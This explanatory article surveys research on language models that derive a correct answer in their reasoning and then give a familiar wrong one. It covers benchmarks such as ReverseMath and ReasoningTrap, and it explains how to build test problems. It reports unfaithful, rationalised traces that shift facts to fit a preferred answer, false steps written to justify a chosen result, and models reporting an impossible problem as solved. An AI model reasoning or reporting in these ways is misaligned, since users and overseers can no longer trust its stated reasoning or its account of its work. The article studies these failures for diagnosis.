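# When language models abandon their own correct derivations for the conventional answer

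## What an override is and how it looks in a reasoning trace

Large language models usually write out some working before they answer a mathematical or logical question. Sometimes they make an error called an override, in which the working reaches the correct result and the model presents that result as its own, but the final answer is the one a reader would expect from the textbook version of the problem or from general opinion.

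Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSEMATH*, print a short example. They took a problem whose answer is 20 and rewrote it so that 20 became a given and one of the original numbers became the unknown. The correct answer to the rewritten problem is −1. The output, from a model they do not name, runs as follows:

1. Harry gets 101 feet.
2. Therefore 100 − 101 = −1. The subtraction is right, and −1 is the correct answer to the rewritten problem.
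3. The number of feet cannot be negative.
4. So "we instead compute" 100 − |−1| = 20, and the answer is 20.

The last calculation is wrong. The bars stand for absolute value, so |−1| is 1, and 100 − 1 is 99, not 20. The model may have remembered 20 from the original problem, but the rewritten question also gives that number, so the output alone doesn't show where the model got it.

The objection in the third line is a sensible check. A student who gets minus one foot should recheck the 101 or the wording of the question. Without checking either, the model keeps the 101, replaces the subtraction with a new formula, and writes down a result that the formula does not give. Zhao and colleagues print the output without the problem, so a reader has to trust their method that −1 is correct. In that method, the answer is a number they removed from the original text, and a second model had to recover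 it.

### How two answers come to stand in one text

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the network takes in all the text so far, including the question, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the step repeats. The model cannot delete earlier tokens, so it can correct itself only by writing more. An override therefore leaves a record, because the abandoned answer stays in the text above its replacement.

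Text a model has already read or written also influences what it writes next. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave models worked solutions in which every step was correct but the stated answer was wrong. One model repeated the wrong answer in 63% of 500 trials and gave the correct one in 28%. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, showed a weaker form of the same effect. The experimenters had planted the wrong answers, so these cases are not overrides, but they show that one written line can outweigh the correct steps above it. In the Harry problem, the remark about negative feet became input for the next token in the same way as the subtraction did.

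A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. Traces vary widely in length. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 125 interactive spatial puzzles and measured an average of 319 reasoning tokens per attempt for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 24,015 for Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). They used open-weight models to study how traces go wrong, because they could read those models' reasoning in full.

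Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning on final answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less so. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, set out the arithmetic for a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Each attempt receives a reward r, and its "advantage" is

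A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose that four of sixteen attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every token in it. The reward depends on the final answer, with no separate penalty for abandoning a correct result. A trace that passes through a wrong answer and recovers therefore gets the positive advantage throughout, whereas one that derives the right result and drops it near the end gets the negative advantage throughout. In the second case, training discourages the good derivation along with the switch.

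Several candidate answers can appear in one trace for ordinary reasons. A model may guess an answer on reading the question, before any working. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research in which excessive reasoning often begins when this early guess conflicts with the later working. A model may also try a second method as a check. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) describe a number-theory problem from a 2025 school competition, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model had solved it correctly by modular arithmetic at 3,000 tokens. At 7,000 tokens it was trying the Chinese remainder theorem, a valid alternative, but made an arithmetic error and got the wrong answer. Lee and colleagues note that some models derive and confirm the same correct answer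 several times before drifting away from it. Second attempts also correct wrong answers, and at short token budgets Zhou, Ling and colleagues found that more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

### Derived, conventional and adopted answers

The derived answer is the result the model reaches through its own working in the trace. The conventional answer is the one a reader would expect from the familiar version of a problem, from a textbook or from general opinion. In the Harry problem, the derived answer is −1 and the conventional answer is 20. In an override, the model derives and adopts a correct answer but then gives the conventional one, which is wrong for the problem as stated.

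Overrides belong to a wider class, correct-answer loss, which covers any trace that contains a correct answer at some point and ends with a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked what would happen in a food web if the gulls disappeared. The model first answered, correctly, that krill would decrease. It later changed its answer to herring, although its own explanation had herring increasing. This is a correct-answer loss, but it would be an override only if herring were the answer people expect, and the example gives no evidence of that. In another case, a model counted six bricks in a picture, then wrote that two were missing on the right and answered five. The picture showed no such gap, and five is not a conventional answer, so this loss is not an override.

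The harder distinction is between mentioning an answer and adopting it. Ding and colleagues examined 293 failed attempts at their puzzles by Kimi K3 and two Qwen3.8 models, and graded how far each trace got in correcting the wrong belief behind the failure. In 89.4% of the attempts the trace questioned that belief at least once. Most went little further: they only raised a doubt, named the correct alternative as an untested possibility, or worked out part of it. In 58 attempts the model reasoned out the correct solution and supported it with an observation or a computation, and in 36 of those 58 it went back to its first, wrong belief. (Claude Opus 5.5 did the grading, and one of the researchers agreed with 92% of its labels in a sample of 50.)

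One of their cases comes close to an override. In this puzzle, the player has to predict the cell where a dropped block comes to rest. The model works out the right cell and gives it as its result, but then submits its initial guess because it is not certain how far the block falls. This is not a clear override because the model's initial guess need not be the conventional answer.

Models do not always adopt a correct solution, even when the complete solution is in the trace. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) inserted the correct solution, including both reasoning and answer, into models' traces. In one case the model still committed to a wrong answer almost every time. When models did accept the inserted answer, they typically remarked that they were running out of time, in one instance nearly 3,000 tokens after the solution had appeared.

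So adoption needs a visible sign. Lee and colleagues look for phrases such as "the answer is X" and for results that the model has boxed as final answers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a study of arithmetic, uses a much stricter test, counting a correct answer as a commitment only if no wrong answer follows it. Halfway through the reasoning, at most 18.8% of traces met that standard in any combination of models tested. The test suits a study of when answers become stable, but it would exclude every override, since an override always has a wrong answer after the right one. For an override, a model counts as having adopted the correct result if it presents that result as its answer at any point.

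Another common technique, used by Caldarella and colleagues, is to cut a trace off after each line and make the model answer at once, which yields a forced answer. They begin before the first line, when the model has written no reasoning, and on many questions the forced answer is already correct. A correct forced answer shows that the model could produce the answer if stopped there, but not that it had derived or adopted it. The trace may contain no working that leads to that answer.

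An override therefore has three conditions:

- The working in the trace derives the answer that is correct for the problem as stated.
- The model adopts that answer, presenting it as its result and not as one possibility among others.
- The conventional answer replaces it as the final answer, and is wrong for the problem as stated.

The Harry output plainly meets the conditions on derivation and replacement. Adoption is less obvious because the model never writes "the answer is −1". A program that searched only for that phrase and boxed results would find only 20 and miss the switch. But the model uses "therefore" to introduce −1 as the result of its working, and the objection that follows makes sense only if −1 is the number of feet the question asked for. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the model derives −1, overrides it, and rationalises 20 after the fact.

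An override does not require a false equation, since a model could switch answers with a plausible excuse or with none. But *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar error in an experiment that steered models towards a chosen answer by changing their internal activations. One puzzle states that Mya finished below Ada in a golf tournament and that Mel finished above Ada, then asks whether Ada could have come first. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, answered no without steering. With steering, it wrote that Mel finishing above Ada "means Ada finished above Mel" and concluded yes. A model pushed towards an answer can therefore write a false step that leads to it. Nobody examined the internal activations of the model that wrote 100 − |−1|, so we don't know whether its answer of 20 was already fixed before it wrote that expression.

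### Other names for overlapping behaviour

"Override" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. Researchers study overlapping behaviour under several other names, each covering a somewhat different set of cases.

Zhao and colleagues use the term "answer anchoring" for any case in which a model gives the original problem's answer to the rewritten problem, regardless of the reasoning that precedes it. The Harry output counts, and so does an output that goes straight to 20 without ever reaching −1.

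Lee and colleagues use the term "answer drift," which has the opposite emphasis. They extract the sequence of answers the model commits to in a trace, and they count the trace as drifting if the last answer is wrong and any earlier one is right. This definition covers abandoned derivations, but the final answer can be any wrong answer, conventional or not.

Harmful overthinking is broader still. Caldarella and colleagues use the term when an answer forced partway through the trace is correct but the final answer is wrong. They contrast it with "verbose" overthinking, where the extra reasoning wastes tokens but leaves the answer correct. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, study the same kind of loss but force answers only every 512 tokens, and call the affected traces "early-correct/final-wrong". Published rates range from 3.4% of traces for a 1.5-billion-parameter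 DeepSeek model on one set of competition problems to a third of questions for Qwen3 on AIME 2025. Zhou, Ling and colleagues count negative flips, in which the answer is correct at one token budget and incorrect at the next. A single problem can contribute several flips, and the model may still recover by the end.

*When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) classifies a different kind of error as "semantic override", in which a problem explicitly gives a symbol or word a new meaning and the model uses the usual meaning anyway. Familiar knowledge displaces what the problem states in both cases, but in a semantic override the model may apply the usual meaning from its first line and never derive the correct answer.

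## Telling an override from other reasoning errors

A final answer that matches the textbook version of a problem does not show how the model got there. The model may have derived the right result and dropped it, or it may have misread the question in its first line and never come near the right result. Five questions about the trace help to tell these cases apart:

1. Does the working derive the answer that is correct for the problem as stated?
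2. Does the model adopt that answer, presenting it as its result?
3. Is the final answer the conventional one?
4. Does the trace give a reason for the switch?
5. Did the model switch without a push from a user or a document?

If the answer to all five questions is yes, the case is a clear override. A trace that gives no reason may still show an override, but the model may instead have made a slip in writing the answer down. A "no" to any of the other four questions points to a different error. It helps to write down the conventional answer before reading the trace, since many wrong answers can look like the expected one afterwards.

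The questions also depend on a correct answer key. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, print a problem that asks for every real number x satisfying

(x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2.

The reference answer is x = 3 or x = −1, but x = −1 makes the denominator zero, so 3 is the only solution. A model that found both values and then rejected −1 would be right, but a marker using this key would conclude that it had abandoned a correct answer.

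### When the model solves a different problem

If a model's working never reaches the correct answer, the cause may be an ordinary slip, such as a wrong sum or a misremembered fact. The model may also have reproduced a stock puzzle solution where it does not fit, the failure for which *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) is named, or changed the problem before solving it.

Jang and colleagues built ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 modified problems, to study such changes. For the mathematical problems, GPT-4o-mini wrote five altered versions of each of 90 AIME problems and 130 hard problems from MATH500, a standard collection of competition mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini filtered out versions that were contradictory, unsolvable or too close to the original, and a human annotator reviewed the rest, leaving 84 of the 1,100 versions. The other 80 problems are classic puzzles with a small change that makes the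 solution trivial. One asks which of 12 coins is heavier after stating that all the coins are identical. Another asks how to make room for a car in an infinite garage that is only partly full.

The researchers sort the failures they saw into three categories:

- **Interpretation overload:** the model tries several readings of the question instead of accepting the plain one, and may drift from one reading to another partway through.
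- **Input distrust:** the model assumes that the question contains a typo, a translation mistake or some other input error, and drops the condition it doubts.
- **Partial instruction attention:** the model follows only some of the instructions, typically the later or more prominent ones.

One puzzle describes a pair of rabbits as "permanently infertile". A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and worked out the Fibonacci growth of the well-known rabbit problem, while a model without long reasoning correctly answered that the population stays constant. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but a model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Both wrong answers are the conventional ones, but neither is an override unless the model first worked out the right answer.

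The effect on accuracy was large. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 72.8% of original AIME problems with its thinking mode on, and 29.6% of the modified ones. To find out how much of this came from misreading, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the first 15 paragraphs of each trace with the reference solution and judge whether the model had taken in the stated conditions. They then computed

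accuracy given perception = correct attempts that pass the check / all attempts that pass the check.

On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B scored 74.3% by this measure with thinking off and 38.3% with thinking on, although more of its attempts passed the check with thinking on (96.3% against 84.2%). The larger Qwen3-235B showed nearly the same gap. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 70% in both modes, and on the modified MATH500 problems o3-mini did better than its non-reasoning counterpart, ChatGPT-4o. The harm from longer reasoning therefore varied between these model families, all from 2025 or earlier.

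These figures do not give an override rate. A trace passes the perception check if part of its opening resembles part of the reference solution. It could pass by restating the infertility condition and then discarding it, without working out that the population stays constant. Some of the failures may be overrides, but finding them would mean reading each trace to see whether the model adopted the correct answer at some point.

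A second measure from the same study tracks where a trace drifts toward the solution to the original problem. Jang and colleagues converted each paragraph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the solutions to the original and modified problems. Their contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Accuracy held up while the ratio stayed below about 40%, then fell sharply. In the reasoning models, contamination tended to grow as the trace went on.

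A simpler check for a single trace is to compare the model's restatement of the problem with the question, word for word. If the model blames a typo, the marker can rerun the problem with a note saying it has no typos. Jang and colleagues tried three versions of such a note with Qwen3-32B, and accuracy on the modified AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%. Most attempts still failed, so a wrong answer after the note does not show that the model understood the problem.

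### When the right answer appears without being adopted

In *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2025) used a test called ProverbIT to study how models handle familiar sayings. They gave 13 models the openings of 100 Italian proverbs and told them to choose the exact ending from five options. Four were invented, including a literal paraphrase of the real ending, and the fifth, "none of the other answers", was always correct. In their English illustration, the paraphrased ending for "Actions speak..." is "at higher volume compared to speech".

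The models mostly knew the proverbs. When the researchers included the real ending as an option, DeepSeek R1 chose correctly for all 100. Without that option, R1 fell to 74, OpenAI's o3, the best performer, fell from 98 to 86, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell from 75 to 6.

Mensa and colleagues read the traces of R1 and Qwen 3, which were available in full, and found that they repeatedly mentioned the real ending, even when the model chose a wrong option. One R1 trace is about the Italian version of "all that glitters is not gold", which ends in the verb *luccica*. R1 writes that no option contains that word, which makes "none of the other answers" correct. It then writes that *lucida* is close enough, dismisses the correct option as unnecessary, and chooses *lucida*.

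That trace is not an override, because the model never presents the correct option as its result. A program that searched for the real proverb ending, or for any mention of the correct letter, would wrongly flag many similar traces as overrides. In many of the puzzle traces that Ding and colleagues graded, the model also never presented the correct answer as its result.

### When a correct trace ends in a different answer

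Sometimes the model commits to an answer in its trace and then gives a different one. Qwen 3 made 113 wrong choices in 300 attempts at ProverbIT. In 14 of these, the trace ended with a sentence such as "The answer is X", where X was the correct letter, but the model then gave a different letter. R1 contradicted its trace in 6 of its 87 wrong choices, and 5 of those traces had the correct answer.

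These 19 cases clearly meet the condition on adoption. Whether they are overrides depends on what replaced the correct answer. The paraphrase is the option closest to the familiar ending, and it accounts for 63 of Qwen's 113 wrong choices, but Mensa and colleagues do not report how many of the 14 contradictions ended in the paraphrase. They also searched for contradictions only among wrong answers, so we don't know how often a wrong trace led to a correct letter.

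The Novel Operator Test, from *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026), shows the same error more clearly. It uses Boolean operators, which combine two true-or-false values into one. AND, for example, gives True only when both inputs are True. Each problem supplies the operator's truth table, which lists the output for every pair of inputs, and asks for the value of a chain such as ((A BLIF B) BLIF C), where BLIF is an invented name for "A and not B". A problem's depth is the number of times the model must apply the operator.

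At depth 7, Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong. In all 31, every step was correct and the last step's result was True, but the model answered False. GPT-4o and o3-mini made no errors at that depth, and Claude made only 5 at depth 8. Rao and colleagues suggest that a chain of seven steps is just long enough to make Claude's reading of its own result unreliable, and that the model becomes more careful on longer chains. They did not test this explanation.

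They did run several checks that help to identify the error:

- **Re-reading.** They pasted each of the 31 traces into a new conversation and asked what value the last step had produced. Claude gave the right value every time, and GPT-4o did so 30 times.
- **Repetition.** They reran the depth-7 problems at three temperatures, which control how much chance enters the choice of each token. The error appeared in 57, 53 and 51 of 900 runs. At the lowest temperature, only 46% of the original 31 errors recurred, so the problem text alone does not determine when the error happens.
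- **A stricter layout.** In a separate run of 300 problems, Claude made 34 errors of the same kind. When the prompt made it look up and write down each row of the truth table, it made none.
- **Mixed operators.** In chains that combined different operators, 17 of Claude's 19 errors followed a correct trace.

In all 31 errors, Claude changed True to False, a pattern that random copying mistakes would not explain. Rao and colleagues think the model may default to False as uncertainty builds up over a long chain. Claude lost a correct answer each time, but these errors are not overrides, because False is not a conventional answer that a textbook would lead a reader to expect for these chains.

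Such contradictions seem to be rare in ordinary mathematics. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) marked the trace and the final answer separately for four open models on MATH500 and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Correct reasoning led to a wrong answer in at most 0.7% of cases for any model on either set. The familiar-sounding options in ProverbIT and the long chains of Rao and colleagues may bring out an error that standard tests seldom show.

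If the trace gives a reason for the switch, the marker should check it like any other step. A valid reason may mean that the model has corrected a real mistake, or that the answer key is wrong. An invalid reason, such as the false absolute-value calculation in the Harry problem, is evidence of an override. In answer thrashing, where a trace goes back and forth between two answers many times, the marker has to judge each switch.

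### When a document or a user pushes the model

The replacement answer can also come from outside the model's reasoning. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) paired 200 factual questions with documents that gave a plausible but wrong answer. It tested eight model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on and off. In one condition, the model saw its own earlier answer and then the document. In another, the prompt told it to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In a third, the prompt told it to use only the document.

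On 71 occasions, all involving obscure facts, the same model gave opposite answers in the first two conditions, following the document in one and rejecting it in the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and compared the two traces using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical texts. The model's arguments were almost as similar when its answers differed (0.784 on average) as when they matched (0.817). Traces about unrelated questions averaged 0.140.

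One question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician. In both traces, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that he was a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki in 1965 and taught guitar. It then rejected the document's claim in one trace but partly accepted it in the other, suggesting that there might be another man of the same name. A reader who saw only the recalled facts could not tell whether the model would accept the claim.

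Open contradiction was much rarer. Among 2,263 responses that followed the document, Jeripity Venkata confirmed one, from Gemini, in which the trace concluded that the document was wrong. That figure may understate the problem, because the total appears to include the condition in which the prompt told models to use only the document. About 98% of the 1,600 responses in that condition complied, so they would account for roughly 1,560 of the 2,263.

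Following a document can be reasonable when the model does not know the fact. On obscure questions, models that gave a lower confidence rating were more likely to follow the document. But if the document contains the conventional answer, the trace may look exactly like an override. Running the problem several times with and without the document separates the two cases. If the model keeps the correct answer only when the document is absent, it was yielding to the document. The same comparison works for a user's objection.

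### What a trace cannot prove

All five questions are about the text a model writes, which may not describe the computation that produced it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in 2025 that there is no specific reason why a reported trace must reflect the model's true reasoning process. Researchers call a trace "faithful" when it reflects that process.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful traces without planting a hint or a bias in the prompt. They asked models reversed pairs of questions, such as whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong once. The researchers generated ten traces for each question and looked for pairs where the model kept giving the same answer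 to both, matching a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question.

In one pair of questions about the release dates of two films, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes to one version in 25 of 25 responses and to the reverse in 23 of 25. It gave different dates for the same film to fit the answer. Each trace looks sensible on its own, and the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared.

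The measured frequency of this behaviour changed a good deal between versions of the paper, falling from 7.0% of pairs to 0.49% for ChatGPT-4o. The current rates for other models are 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that rewording a question may change the facts a model recalls, and those facts may then determine the answer. As evidence against this, they report that the lean towards yes or no is partly visible in the network's internal activations before the reasoning begins.

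An override could involve the same kind of rationalisation. The model might already favour the conventional answer when it writes an objection to the derived one, and the objection would then not explain the choice. Forced answers give some evidence of this. If they stop changing partway through a trace, the sentences that follow probably came after the decision, according to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). But the paper warns that this does not settle whether a trace is faithful, because reasoning that affects the answer can still misdescribe how the model reached it.

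The opposite case, a wrong trace followed by a correct answer, also shows how loosely the two can be connected. Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 write a false calculation for each problem, such as 3 + 4 = 6, inserted it into a model's reasoning, and let the model continue. In one example, the trace reached $20 because of the error, but the model correctly answered $18 without acknowledging the mistake. Three DeepSeek-R1 models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, recovered silently like this on 55% to 78% of the GSM8K problems and 41% to 59% of the MATH500 problems. Qwen3-4B more often corrected the error openly, but it still recovered silently on 20.1% of the GSM8K problems and 10.8% of the MATH500 problems.

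Memory of published answers does not seem to explain these recoveries, since they continued on newly written problems. They also continued when the researchers hid the question, leaving the model only the corrupted trace. The model may still have recalculated from correct numbers left in the trace. Phan and colleagues argue instead that models have a hidden ability to detect errors. They found a consistent difference in internal activations between silent recoveries and ordinary correct runs, and adding that difference to a model's activations made it better at spotting mistakes. Without planted errors, however, silent recovery occurred in at most 1.9% of cases.

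Whichever explanation is right, the final answer does not always match the trace's conclusion. In the Novel Operator Test, Rao and colleagues describe the traces behind Claude's 31 errors as faithful and correct, but their program checked only that the steps were correct. It could not check whether Claude's answer depended on them. Reasoning and answers can also mismatch outside arithmetic and logic. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* tested a model on visual pattern puzzles and had a second model judge the reasoning separately from the result. In 38% of 480 evaluations, the reasoning was judged sound but the answer was wrong, or the reasoning was judged flawed but the answer was right.

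"Override" describes only what a trace can show, which is that the model wrote a correct answer, presented it as its result, and then replaced it with another. The term leaves the cause open because a trace can't show when the network settled on the final answer, whether the derivation influenced that answer, or whether the stated reason caused the switch.

### Signs and tests

| Error | Sign in the trace | Test that separates it |
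|---|---|---|
| Override | The model derives and adopts the correct answer, then ends with the conventional one | Pose a problem with the same working but no familiar answer, and see whether the switch disappears |
| Ordinary mistake | A false step or fact comes before any correct answer | Check each step against the problem |
| Changed problem | The model rewrites a condition, ignores it or calls it a typo | Compare the model's restatement with the question, then rerun with a note that there are no typos |
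| Answer mentioned but not adopted | The correct answer appears only as an option, a doubt or a partial result | Look for a line that presents it as the result |
| Contradicted trace | The last step and the final answer differ, with no reason given | Paste the trace into a new conversation and ask what the last step produced |
| Other correct-answer loss | A wrong answer that nobody would expect replaces the correct one | Compare it with a conventional answer written down beforehand |
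| Yielding to pressure | The replacement matches a document or a user's message | Rerun several times with and without that material |
| Rationalised answer | Often none in a single trace; facts or standards shift between traces | Ask the reversed question and compare |
| Silent recovery | A wrong conclusion comes before a correct final answer | Mark the trace and the answer separately |

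## Building test problems whose familiar answer is wrong

A $40 shirt at 25% off costs $30. A model that answers $30 may have calculated the price or remembered it from a similar exercise, and the answer alone does not show which. The model also cannot override a correct derivation with the conventional answer on this problem, because both give $30. A test for overrides needs problems whose conventional answer is wrong, and the tester has to know both the conventional answer and the correct one before running the model.

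Reversing the shirt problem produces one. The new question states that a shirt costs $30 after a 25% discount and asks for the price before the discount. If p is that price, then 0.75p = 30 and p = 40. Three answers are now worth watching for:

- 40 is correct.
- 30 is the answer to the original problem.
- 37.50 comes from adding 25% to the sale price, an ordinary mistake about percentages.

A trace would be a candidate for an override if the model worked out 40, gave it as the price and then settled on 30, but not if its final answer was 37.50.

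### The construction steps

1. Choose a familiar problem and check that the models know it.
2. Change a condition so that the familiar answer becomes wrong.
3. Verify that the new problem has exactly one correct answer.
4. Write down the old answer before running any model.
5. Add a control that needs the same working and is equally difficult, but has no familiar answer.

Testers often skip the check in the first step and assume that a published problem is familiar to the model. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores, which estimate how far a model has memorised a dataset, for the MATH collection of competition problems. Llama-3.2-3B scored 51.2%, Qwen3-4B 45.9% and Gemma-2-2B 26.3%, against about 14.8% for Pythia-1.4B, the comparison model. Changing a problem can also easily remove its familiarity. Every model scored 0.0% on a version of GSM8K that kept the wording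 but redefined the arithmetic operators. If a model no longer treats a modified problem as similar to the original, the old answer may not influence its response.

Models may not favor a puzzle's original answer even when the puzzle is well known. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) took public logic puzzles, each with a unique solution, removed clues until several solutions were valid, and asked three small open models to give one. The models chose the original solution about as often as predicted by a forecast that ignored which solution was the original. The differences were +0.51, −0.05 and +0.60 percentage points, with margins of error of roughly five or six points. Nobody knows whether the models had seen these puzzles in training, so they may not have memorized the original solutions, or they may have memorized them without this affecting their choices.

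For the second step, the change must alter the answer as well as the wording. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), disguising classic probability puzzles while keeping their structure lowered accuracy by more than 20% on average. That tests how far a model depends on familiar wording, but it cannot reveal an override because the old answer is still correct. The paper also alters the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses a door and may then switch to another, so that switching is wrong instead of right. Several models still advised switching. The puzzles of Jang and colleagues, those in *PHANTOM RECALL*, and the school problems in *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) also change a condition to make the stock solution wrong.

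In programming, the familiar answer is often a method. *AlgoBench* (2026) alters coding problems so that the original algorithm fails, for example by making the input too large for a slow method to finish in time, or by changing the problem so that the argument for a simple greedy method no longer holds. When the changes were larger, models were less accurate and had a higher "trap rate", the benchmark's measure of how often they fall back on the old approach. A tester who made only large changes could not tell how much of the failure came from using the familiar method and how much from the problem being harder.

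The control in the fifth step addresses that difficulty. MATH-Perturb, a set of altered competition problems, provides part of this control by giving each original a simple and a hard variant. In *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026), Qwen3-8B solved 94.0% of the simple variants and 84.0% of the hard ones, and the other five models also did worse on the hard ones. The simple variants show that new wording or numbers did not cause the whole drop. But because they are easier than the hard variants, they cannot show whether the rest came from a familiar method or from added difficulty.

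How a tester selects problems also affects the measured error rate. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes instructions for turning famous puzzles into "unpuzzles" with trivial solutions. The writers had to check that large models still gave the old solution or answer, and start again if they did not. This produces many failures to study but inflates the error rate, because the writers discarded the problems that models got right.

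### ReverseMath

Zhao and colleagues automated the changing and checking of problems with ReverseMath, the method behind the example in which a model replaced −1 with 20. It has four stages:

1. **Masking.** A program finds the numbers in a problem, including number words up to 100, and hides one at random. For the shirt, suppose that it hides the 40.
2. **Supplying the answer.** The program adds the original answer, 30, as a known fact and asks for the hidden value.
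3. **Rewriting.** Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, turns this into a natural problem without revealing the 40.
4. **Verification.** Gemini 3 Flash then tries to solve the new problem. It returns an answer, a warning that there is more than one, or a warning that the text leaks the answer. A program accepts the problem only if the answer matches the hidden number. Otherwise the process starts again, up to a set number of attempts.

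The wording of a problem can leak a hidden number in subtle ways. One problem asks how many ways seven people can sit around a table if no two of "the 3 people Pierre, Rosa, and Thomas" sit together. Hiding the 3 has no effect because the reader can count the names. Other numbers, such as the 1 in "1 day I went to", can't be recovered once hidden.

The method produced an accepted reversal for 1,528 of 1,540 problems. A match with the hidden number is good evidence that a problem has the intended answer, but weaker evidence that it has no other. That depends on the verifier's judgement. No person reviewed the problems, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier may reject valid problems that it finds too hard. It may also accept bad ones. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found that models can recognise that a problem is impossible and still report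 it as solved.

The researchers ran 20 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on the original and reversed problems from six benchmarks. Each model attempted every problem ten times. In the table below, the first result column shows the number of models whose average accuracy rose or fell after reversal, and the second shows the share of answers to reversed problems that matched the original answer.

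| Benchmark | Reversed problems | Models up / down | Repeated the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 96 | 5 / 15 | 1.4% |
| MGSM (similar problems in 11 languages) | 1,100 | 11 / 8 | 1.8% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 100 | 12 / 7 | 2.9% |
| AgentCoMa (arithmetic with common sense) | 176 | 6 / 14 | 0.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 28 | 8 / 12 | 1.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 28 | 14 / 6 | 0.4% |

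Reversal does not make every problem harder. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell from 56.8% to 37.5% on AIME 2024, while Gemma3-12B rose from 14.3% to 46.4% on AIME 2025. Zhao and colleagues attribute the large gains partly to low starting scores and the small number of problems. Some of the reversed problems may also be easier.

The output limit of 8,192 tokens for AIME and 4,096 for the other benchmarks could have affected the scores too, since it is short for models that write long traces. Qwen3-32B scored only 84.1% on the original GSM8K problems, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 92.0%. If the limit cut off the larger model's traces, some of its wrong answers are weak evidence about its reasoning.

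Average scores also hide changes in which problems a model solves. On MATH500, overall accuracy barely changed, but for 13.5% of the problems on average, a model solved the original form and failed the reversed one, judging by the majority of the ten attempts. Related models tended to fail on the same problems. For each pair of models, Zhao and colleagues divided the number of these failures that both models had by the number that at least one had. The result averaged 0.382 for models in the same family and 0.177 for models from different families. Shared training data could explain this, as could smaller models learning from the outputs of larger ones.

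When a model solved the original problem but not the reversed one, its wrong answer rarely matched the original answer. The two matched in 1.5% of cases on MATH500 and in 3.7% on the Swahili problems in MGSM, the highest rate for any benchmark or language. Models generally repeated the original answer more often on older benchmarks than on newer ones, which fits the idea that they remember the older benchmarks' answers. Zhao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because they could not inspect the training data.

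They also looked for false arithmetic, like the calculation that turned −1 into 20, among the answers that repeated the original. They found it in 16.9% of those cases on GSM8K and 27.3% on AIME 2025. Twenty models making ten attempts at each of 28 AIME problems produce 5,600 answers. About 22 of those (0.4%) repeated the original, so the 27.3% probably represents only six answers.

#### Training on reversed problems

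Reversed problems have known answers, so they can also serve as training data. Zhao and colleagues used GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, to train four small models on 1,000 GSM8K problems. One version of each model trained on the problems and their reversals, and another trained on two copies of each problem, so both had the same amount of data.

Training with reversals gave the best score in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, including two ties. The researchers count 17 combinations in which it beat duplication, but their printed scores show 18. Qwen2.5-3B reached 48.5% on MATH500 with reversals, 46.2% with duplicates and 45.6% without extra training. On GSM8K itself, duplication beat reversals for three of the four models.

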